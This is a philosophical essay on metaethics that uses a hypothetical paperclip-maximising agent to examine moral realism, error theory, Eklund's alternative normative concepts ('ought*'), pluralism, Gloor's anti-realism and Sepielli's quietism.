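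Chappell accepts that we were lucky to end up with a reasonable psychology, if we did. But someone who was lucky to have a good arithmetic teacher doesn't get her sums right by luck. When we think of all the crazy values we might have had, he recommends the response "Thank goodness I didn't!"

The paperclip agent could say the same about its own design. Chappell admits there is no neutral way to test whose values are right, and says the correct view would have to look like this to people who reject it. He also doesn't think it would matter if someone actually built the agent. If two similar thermometers give different readings, one has probably malfunctioned, and it could be mine. But the human and the paperclip agent both know that neither has made a mistake in reasoning, so the human learns nothing from the agent's existence that she couldn't have learned by imagining it. Parfit was more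 worried, and thought that if many people would still disagree with us under ideal conditions, we would have to ask, "How could we be so special?"

Chappell also argues that Street's theory is self-defeating. If the paperclip agent's judgment that it ought to melt the bridge withstands all scrutiny from its point of view, then on Street's theory the agent ought to melt the bridge. But a realist may judge that no one in the agent's position ought to melt it, whatever they want. If that judgment withstands all scrutiny from the realist's point of view, then it is also true on Street's theory, and the theory implies a contradiction. Street accepts that she has to show that no coherent agent could hold such a view.

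She could avoid the contradiction by saying that each judgment is true only relative to the point of view of whoever makes it. The human and the agent would then both be right, as they are on Yudkowsky's account. William Fitzpatrick suggested to Chappell that the theory might instead cover only judgments about one's own present circumstances. Chappell replies that it would then not cover what people should do in any other circumstances.

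### Whether we should be making helium

If the right values don't depend on anyone's desires, our own could be as mistaken as the paperclip agent's. Carlsmith asks whether we might have overriding reason to maximise the amount of helium in the universe, even though no human would ever see the appeal. Future philosophers might prove this, and everyone might follow the proof and still feel no inclination to make helium. Aliens better attuned to value would see the time we spend enjoying games and our families as an appalling waste.

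Carlsmith compares three views. *Externalist realism* holds that the standard for what you should do is independent of what you want, and that you could understand it completely without being moved by it. *Internalist realism* also holds that the standard is independent, but adds that anyone who fully understood what was good about helium would come to want it. *Internalist anti-realism* holds that you should pursue whatever you would care about if you understood everything, so the standard comes from you.

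| View | Could full understanding leave us indifferent to what we should do? | What should the paperclip agent do? |
|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | Yes | Whatever the independent standard requires |
| Internalist realism | No | Whatever the independent standard requires |
| Internalist anti-realism | No | Make paperclips |

Internalist realism appeals to Carlsmith most, but he finds it hard to make sense of because it requires facts that could change the desires of anyone who understood them, whatever that person wanted before. Williams had the same difficulty with external reasons. Internalist anti-realism avoids this difficulty but implies that a coherent paperclip maximiser should make paperclips. We could fight it or trade with it, but we couldn't claim that objective normative facts favoured our side.

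Externalist realism has a drawback that Carlsmith calls alienation. He imagines waking up in Hell, where demons tell him that God wants him to stay in his cage. On either internalist view, he can be sure that if he understood the situation, he would wholeheartedly endorse whatever he should do. On externalist realism, it might be right for him to stay in the cage even though he could never see why, however wise he became. He cares more about avoiding this alienation than about whether realism is true.

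One reader replied that if we understood that we should make helium but didn't want to, we should conclude that our motivation was broken and try to fix it. Carlsmith agreed that an externalist could say this. He still found it strange that someone could understand everything about reality and be unable to see what was good about helium.

Chappell's view seems closest to externalist realism, because he doesn't claim that every agent who knows all the facts would come to want the right things. An agent with a fitting psychology would want whatever was worth wanting, but nothing guarantees that we have one. He can still deny that the helium case should worry us much. The concept of a reason doesn't rule out that helium is what matters, but that doesn't make it likely. Before doing the division, a Pebblesorter may say that 1957 might be prime, although it could not have been. Similarly, a realist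 can say that helium might be what matters and also think that this is almost certainly false and, if false, could never have been true.

The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect, because the Pebblesorter can do the division and we have no similar procedure for checking whether helium matters. The realist's confidence that it doesn't comes from the same human concerns that the aliens would regard as our defect. But we also have no neutral proof that the agent who expects no more sunrises is wrong, and we remain confident that the sun will rise.

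In part of Carlsmith's story, a whole species accepts the proof and remains completely unmoved. This may be impossible, because people who have the concept of a reason may have to be at least somewhat inclined to do what they judge there is most reason to do. Carlsmith also imagines people who start making helium out of duty, saying that it seems weird but apparently "making helium is the thing". They would at least be acting on their judgment, though they would get no more satisfaction from the helium than the paperclip agent would from sparing the bridge.

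## Whether anything answers to the concept

People who make helium because they think it is their duty assume that some standard really requires it. We and the paperclip agent could share the concept of such a standard even if no such standard existed. Witch-hunters, for example, shared the concept of a witch and understood each other when they disagreed about which of their neighbours were witches, even though there were no witches.

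### Mackie's error theory

J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral judgments are much like the witch-hunters' accusations. He thought people who call an act wrong normally mean that it breaks a requirement that holds whatever anyone wants. He also thought there are no such requirements, so these judgments are false. Mackie could therefore agree with Chappell about what the concept is meant to pick out.

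Mackie's best-known argument is that objective requirements would be too strange to believe in. An objective requirement to spare the bridge would be a fact that by itself called for everyone to spare it, including an agent that cared only about paperclips. Mackie thought that nothing else in the world is like this. The bridge's weight, for example, does not by itself require anyone to do anything with the bridge. He also thought that we would need a special faculty to detect such a requirement, and he found it mysterious how the requirement could be connected to ordinary facts. We say that it would be wrong to melt the bridge because people need it to reach the hospital, and he would ask what feature of the world this "because" refers to.

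Mackie also argued from moral disagreement. He thought that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, and not the other way round. The paperclip agent would add little to this argument, because it values paperclips only because someone built it to. Someone could also build a machine to believe that the Earth is flat, and its disagreement with us would not suggest that there is no fact about the Earth's shape.

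If there are no objective requirements, we need another explanation for why so many people believe in them. The philosopher Michael Ruse suggested that evolution gave us this belief because it makes us better at cooperating. An artificial agent might acquire both the concept and the mistaken belief by learning from us.

Mackie was writing about morality, and he did not deny that "if you want paperclips, melt some steel" can be good advice. But an error theory about Chappell's concept has to cover reasons in general. Bart Streumer defends such a theory, which covers reasons for belief and so implies that there is no reason to believe the theory itself. Streumer argues that nobody can believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it. He concludes that no one can believe his theory, though it may still be true.

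On this theory, the human and the paperclip agent share a concept and contradict each other, but both are mistaken, since there is neither most reason to melt the bridge nor most reason to leave it standing. The agent is still right that the town's needs don't count in favour of anything, and the human is right that paperclips don't either. But it doesn't follow that the agent *may* melt the bridge, if "may" means that a correct standard permits it, because there is no correct standard.

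Chappell thought that a naturalist, someone who believes only in what the sciences could describe, should prefer an error theory to Yudkowsky's account. His advice is good only if aiming at a mind-independent standard is essential to the concept. A naturalist who thinks it isn't essential can give up that aim and still truly say that some acts are right.

Mackie's opponents often answer that his argument proves too much. If facts that call for an action are too strange to exist, facts that call for a belief seem just as strange, and then his argument gives us no reason to believe its conclusion. Streumer accepts this consequence. A less drastic anti-realist can say that we still revise our beliefs by standards we accept, such as fit with the evidence, and that nothing beyond our acceptance makes those standards correct. Mackie could then argue with us, because we share the standards. But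 he could say only that, by our standards, the agent who never expects another sunrise is mistaken about how to reason.

### A community with a different "ought"

Matti Eklund argued in a 2017 book that even if Mackie is wrong and there are facts about what one ought to do, those facts would not give some realists everything they want.

Suppose that a colony of paperclip-makers has never met us and that, as in Eklund's imagined community, their "ought" has the same role as ours but refers to something else. Following Eklund, we can write their word as "ought\*", and suppose that one ought\* to do whatever yields the most paperclips. The colonists are then right about the bridge, because they are using their own concept, whereas the paperclip agent is using ours and may be wrong.

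1. We ought to leave the bridge standing, and this doesn't depend on what anyone wants.
2. We ought\* to melt the bridge, and this doesn't depend on what anyone wants either.
3. We can truly tell the colonists that they ought to do what they ought to do. They can truly answer that we ought\* to do what we ought\* to do.
4. It seems that we should be able to ask which of the two concepts to act on. But if we ask which one we *ought* to act on, the answer is trivially ours, and if we ask which one we *ought\** to act on, it is trivially theirs.
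5. If we avoid both words, we can ask only descriptive questions, such as which concept has been in use longer. The answers don't tell us which concept to act on.
6. So either there is a further question that nobody can state, or there is no further question and nothing favours our concept over theirs.

Eklund illustrates the third step with a community that is about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them they ought not to. They agree, but say they ought\* to. We object that what they ought\* to do isn't what they really ought to do. They agree again, and add that what one ought to do isn't what one really ought\* to do. Nothing they say is false, yet as the child dies we may feel that they have missed something, and may also begin to suspect that we have.

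McPherson, in *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of Eklund's book of the same name, calls this symmetry alarming and points out that it leads to a new kind of scepticism. Even if all our beliefs about what we ought to do were true, and we always acted on them, we might still be getting something important wrong, because our standard might be the wrong one to meet. The worry about helium was instead that our values might not meet the standard.

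Yudkowsky's account implied a similar symmetry between the human and the paperclip agent, and Chappell attributed it to the idea that the speaker's values fix what "right" refers to. But the symmetry remains even if values play no part in fixing the reference. Whether an act yields the most paperclips doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so the colonists' standard is as mind-independent as ours. A realist therefore needs more than a mind-independent standard to say that the colonists are mistaken.

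*Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) distinguishes two kinds of realist. A *mere realist* thinks only that some normative claims are true independently of anyone's mind, and can accept that there are also facts about what one ought\* to do. An *ardent realist* thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. The colony is a problem for the ardent realist because reality seems to contain both properties without favouring either.

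McPherson complains that Eklund explains ardent realism only by metaphor and names no actual philosopher who holds it. He also suspects the symmetry will trouble many people who don't consider themselves ardent realists. Chappell is probably closer to ardent realism than to mere realism. He thinks aliens who value pain are wrong about what matters, and presumably wouldn't be satisfied to hear that they were right about what matters\*.

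### Can anything break the symmetry?

Eklund thinks an ardent realist who tries to say what makes our concept privileged faces a dilemma. If "privileged" is a normative word, meaning something like "the one we ought to use", the colonists will have a matching word, "privileged\*", that applies to their concept. If it is a descriptive word, we can learn which concept is privileged and still not know which to act on. Someone else could also claim that a different descriptive property confers privilege.

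The realist may say that our concept is privileged because it refers to a more elite property, meaning one that marks a more basic similarity between things. Eklund replies with an example about taste. Suppose one community enjoys exactly the foods that contain a certain chemical, while another enjoys a varied mix of foods. "Tasty" then refers to a more elite property in the first community, but this doesn't show that its members have better taste. Likewise, yielding paperclips might be a more elite property than anything humans value, and we wouldn't take that as a reason to melt the bridge.

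A realist could say instead that our "ought" picks out a *normative* property and theirs doesn't. Eklund answers that the colonists can claim that theirs is normative\*. McPherson thinks this is one of the book's central moves and objects that Eklund makes it in a single paragraph. The objection is reasonable, since a realist who believes in a real difference between normative properties and others won't give it up just because someone can coin a parallel term. But the realist still has to explain the difference in a way that helps someone deciding between the two concepts.

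The ardent realist can also deny that the colony is possible. If all concepts with the role of "ought" must refer to the same property, as Wedgwood's theory implies, then the colonists' word refers to the same property as ours, and they are wrong about the bridge. According to McPherson, Eklund considers this the ardent realist's only potentially defensible reply.

Even this may not be enough. Eklund imagines a more exotic community whose action-guiding concepts don't correspond one to one with ours. Its members might have no word for what one ought to do, and might plan their lives with several concepts, each connected to action in a slightly different way. None of these would have the same role as "ought", so we couldn't use a theory about that role to work out what they refer to. We could still wonder whether to live by our system of concepts or by theirs, and we would have the same trouble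 stating the question.

If the two concepts nearly always applied to the same acts, the problem would be small. We could be confident about any act that we both ought and ought\* to do, and treat the rest as unsettled. Eklund points out that a realist who says this no longer gives special importance to our own "ought", because what matters is now what all the rival concepts have in common. Our concept and the colonists' would overlap very little, perhaps only on rescuing people who make paperclips.

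One could also insist that there is a fact about which concept is privileged, but that no one can express it. Eklund mentions this option for completeness and finds it rather desperate, because if nobody can state the question, presumably nobody can think it either.

Finally, we could accept the symmetry. Eklund calls it *complacent* to accept it while still giving questions about what we ought to do the same importance as before. He thinks it is more reasonable to conclude that these questions matter less than we thought. If I care about the town and not about what reality favours, the colonists' facts need not disturb me. Yudkowsky recommends roughly this attitude, but it doesn't help someone who turned to realism in order to say that the colonists were missing something.

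### Whether expressivists escape

Expressivists may seem to be in a better position, because they don't begin with a property that a word refers to. Eklund (2026) examines whether this helps, and allows that an expressivist could share the ardent realist's ambition. Hare, whose view was similar to expressivism, thought that moral judgments prescribe actions, apply equally to everyone in the same situation and override other considerations. He tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features alone. If he had succeeded, consequentialism would have had a kind of objective backing without any independent moral facts.

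But a realist could use the same derivation, so it gives expressivists no special advantage. The derivation also depends on judgments having a very specific role. The colonists could make judgments with a slightly different role, and we could then ask why anyone should make moral judgments rather than those.

Gibbard's "last ought before action" doesn't settle the matter either, because even if every agent that thinks normatively must have a concept with that role, these concepts may not all refer to the same thing.

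An expressivist can also appeal to a deflationary view of truth. If I use both "ought" and "ought\*" to express approval, I will call both "one ought to spare the bridge" and "one ought\* to spare the bridge" true, so I will conclude that the two words apply to the same acts. Eklund thinks this shows only that I approve of the same acts whichever word I use. It doesn't show that anything in reality makes my approval correct.

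Golub argues that expressivism does solve the problem. If the colonists' concept is too unlike ours to compete with it, we can ignore it. If it does compete, we can argue on ethical grounds that our claims are true and the colonists' are false. Eklund asks in reply why ours would be true and theirs false. If we explain this by how the world is, or by the role of "ought", a realist can give the same explanation. If we explain it by saying that proper ethical inquiry leads to our answers, Golub has to say why everyone's inquiry would lead there. If different inquirers reach different answers, truth will be relative to the inquirer, which no ardent realist wants.

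Golub could reply that the question "Why is it true that one ought to spare the bridge?" has an ordinary answer, which is that people need the bridge. On a deflationary view, there is nothing more to explain. That seems right for an expressivist who wants only to keep saying what mere realists say. It won't satisfy an ardent realist, since the colonists can give an equally ordinary answer about paperclips.

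Eklund describes another way expressivism might help. After we have worked out what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do, we still have to decide what to do. Perhaps the mysterious further question is just this practical one, which we answer by making a decision rather than by discovering a fact. This would explain why a question seems to remain, but it gives up the idea that reality favours an answer.

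### Many standards, all equally real

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane reached a similar conclusion by comparing ethics with mathematics. In Euclid's geometry, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. In other consistent geometries there are no such lines, or many. A *pluralist* about mathematics thinks each geometry truly describes its own kind of lines. If we accept this, there is little point in asking which geometry is true, unless we are asking about physical space.

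*The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) discusses Clarke-Doane's application of the idea to ethics. Suppose that every consistent ethical theory is true of its own properties, so that besides goodness and obligation there are "shgoodness" and "shobligation", and so on for every other theory. A mathematician can study more than one geometry, but we can't both melt the bridge and leave it standing, so discovering that several standards are equally real would not end our deliberation. Clarke-Doane concludes that "even knowledge of the normative facts may fail to resolve a normative deliberation". He thinks that the question of what to do remains, and that no belief answers it.

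Eklund agrees that pluralism may matter but thinks this version is too easy to accept, because the existence of many properties threatens no one. Suppose you ought+ to do whatever you ought to do, except help someone cross the street on a Thursday. That property exists, but it shouldn't trouble anyone deciding whether to help a pedestrian on a Thursday. Even a Kantian can agree that some acts maximise happiness, and so that the property utilitarians care about exists.

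Pluralism becomes a threat if concepts with the same role as "ought" could refer to these other properties. Eklund adds that the role has to be part of the word's meaning. It isn't enough that people use a word for maximising happiness to guide their actions only because they are convinced that maximising happiness is right. On this reading, Clarke-Doane's pluralism is the view that communities like the colony are possible, and Eklund argues that it raises the challenge he had already presented.

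He also doubts Clarke-Doane's conclusion that realism is in tension with the objectivity of practical questions. Clarke-Doane calls these questions objective because we have to do exactly one thing. But that shows only that each deliberation, including the paperclip agent's, has to end in one answer, not that the answer is correct.

If "what to do" stands for something less than a decision, there may also be "what to do\*", and the same problem arises again. If it stands for a decision, Clarke-Doane's point may be only that someone can know what she ought to do without deciding to do it, which many philosophers already accept. People who reject realism also face the problem, so Eklund sees no special conflict between realism and objectivity. Clarke-Doane still believes that a question remains after all the facts are settled, while Eklund says only that ardent realists are committed to there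 being such a question.

If pluralism of this kind is true, Chappell may still be right that the human and the paperclip agent use one concept and that at least one of them is wrong about what there is most reason to do. But the agent could point to another standard, just as real, that it meets perfectly. Its mistake would then look less serious than it did when there seemed to be only one standard.

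### Gloor on "objectively good"

Mackie thought we know well enough what an objective requirement would be, and that there are none. Lukas Gloor, who has defended moral anti-realism at length, doubts that realists have even specified what they are looking for. He criticizes the idea that reasons are *irreducibly normative*, meaning that we can't explain what they are in any other terms and that they don't depend on what anyone wants.

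Gloor illustrates the problem with "super-reasons". A super-reason is a mind-independent property of an act that makes it something we ought to do, and we know nothing else about it. For all we know, we have a super-reason to clap our hands three times every Friday. Gloor thinks we shouldn't care about super-reasons, because we cared about things like kindness, and "ought" is no longer tied to those things and might apply to anything at all.

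Realists will object that they don't mean super-reasons, and they give examples of what they do mean. One of Parfit's is that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. Gloor replies that nearly everyone already accepts this, including anti-realists, who can explain it by what human beings care about. Realism would make a difference only in disputed cases, such as whether we have reason to bring new happy people into existence. But we can't learn how to settle those from the obvious examples.

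Gloor gives the example of learning the word "game". A child who has only seen games with a single winner and a child who has often seen everyone win together may disagree about whether some new activity is a game, and no further fact settles which child is right. By contrast, anyone who knows some chemistry can use the formula H2O to tell ice from dry ice. Gloor concludes that realists have to supply something like the formula, namely a particular ethical theory or a way of deriving one. He allows that Parfit may escape the objection, because Parfit thought the main ethical theories were converging.

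Gloor also wrote a dialogue about a moral realist called Bob, who has built a safe and helpful superintelligent AI and asks it to do the most good. The AI offers to work out what Bob would value if he had plenty of time to think and could talk to the best philosophers in history. Bob refuses, because his own values might be biased, and asks for what is objectively good. The AI tells him that "objectively good" doesn't single out anything definite. It estimates a 0.2% chance that it is wrong in a way that would matter to a fully informed Bob.

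Bob wants the AI to act on that chance. The AI warns him that it would have to spend most of the universe's resources on further inquiry, and might end up maximising something like entropy or complexity. Bob is horrified and tells it to consider only interpretations related to the wellbeing of sentient creatures. But to say this, he has to rely on his own view of what is good, which he had refused to do.

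Gloor stipulates that the AI has good grounds for rejecting realism, so the dialogue isn't evidence against it. The dialogue does show how little guidance "do what is objectively good" gives to an agent that has to ignore every human opinion about what is good. Chappell would not ask anyone to ignore all those opinions. If Bob has what Chappell calls a fitting psychology, he can treat his concern for sentient creatures as a guide to the standard. He would then be trusting his own values, as Gloor says, but trusting them to be right about that standard.

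Gloor's demand for a theory also seems too strong. People talked about water long before they had a formula that would distinguish it from every similar liquid. Gloor can answer that they had samples of water, which turned out to share a structure, while we don't know that the obvious examples of reasons do. But the paperclip agent's "ought" is more than a label because it plays a role in deciding what to do, and the concept of a super-reason has no such role. Gloor's argument therefore casts more doubt on whether the concept of a reason picks anything out than on whether two agents can share it.

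### Quietist replies

Quietists deny that ethical claims need something outside ethics to make them true. Andrew Sepielli, who defends this position in *Pragmatist Quietism* (2022), holds that nothing is relevant to fundamental ethical questions unless it matters ethically in its own right, as pain and freedom do. He thinks we are right not to consult a theory of reference when we make a hard moral decision, and that neither sceptics nor realists can settle ethical questions by appealing to one.

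Other quietists had already replied to worries like Mackie's. Parfit thought that there are moral truths but that no part of reality makes them true, so we don't have to find room in the world for strange objects or forces. T. M. Scanlon thought that each subject, such as mathematics or ethics, settles questions by its own standards, as long as its claims don't conflict with those of another subject. He thought many things are objectively wrong by the standards of ethics. Sepielli is sympathetic but complains that neither explains how this is possible.

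David Enoch and Tristram McPherson use the quietists' own view to argue against them. Suppose the colonists talk about "schmeasons", which count in favour of making paperclips. If the standards for reasons settle what reasons there are, the standards for schmeasons presumably settle what schmeasons there are. Quietists say that ethics needs no support from outside, so they can't appeal to anything outside it to justify preferring reasons to schmeasons. Eklund thinks the problem is real but doubts that it is unique to quietism, since the rival properties seem to exist on any reasonable view of what the world contains.

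Sepielli divides the challenge into cases according to how *thin* the two concepts are. A concept is thinner the less we learn about something from knowing that the concept applies to it. "Generous" is fairly thick, because only certain kinds of acts can be generous, while "ought" is very thin. The table lists a reply a quietist could make in each case.

| How the concepts compare | A possible reply |
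|---|---|
| Both are completely thin | They are one concept with two names, and we disagree with the colonists about what to do |
| "Reason" is thinner than "schmeason" | We can ask whether there is any reason to do what schmeasons favour |
| They are equally thin, but neither is completely thin | We can look for a thinner concept and use it to ask which of the two to follow |

If both concepts are completely thin, the colonists are in the same position as the paperclip agent, and we can argue with them about whether paperclips are worth a bridge. Eklund would object that two such concepts might still refer to different things. A quietist can reply that this claim about reference has no bearing on whether to melt the bridge.

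The colonists might instead have built paperclips into the meaning of "schmeason". We could then understand the word and still wonder whether to care about schmeasons, as we can with etiquette. In the remaining case, the answer depends on whether a thinner concept is available. Eklund suggests that even if all our present concepts are somewhat thick, we could perhaps introduce a perfectly thin one. If its role fixed its reference, we could use it to ask which of the other concepts to act on, a question we otherwise couldn't state.

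Sepielli also tries to supply the explanation he finds missing from Parfit and Scanlon. He compares disputes in moral philosophy with the dispute over whether the man goes round the squirrel. In both, he thinks, the disputants aren't disagreeing about how the world is, and neither answer would help anyone predict anything. But our answer about the squirrel makes no difference to anyone's life, while our ethical beliefs affect what we do and feel. So it matters ethically which ones we hold, and he thinks this is enough for there to be right answers.

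This explanation starts from claims about what is valuable, which may seem to be what needed explaining. Sepielli replies that every explanation stops somewhere and that he prefers to stop at value. In the 3:16 AM interview *Pragmatist Quietism in Meta-Ethics*, he argues that his approach explains at least as much as its rivals. A colonist could offer the same explanation with value\* in place of value. Sepielli can answer that anyone who accepted the colonist's explanation would put paperclips before people. This is an ethical objection, and a quietist thinks only ethical objections count.
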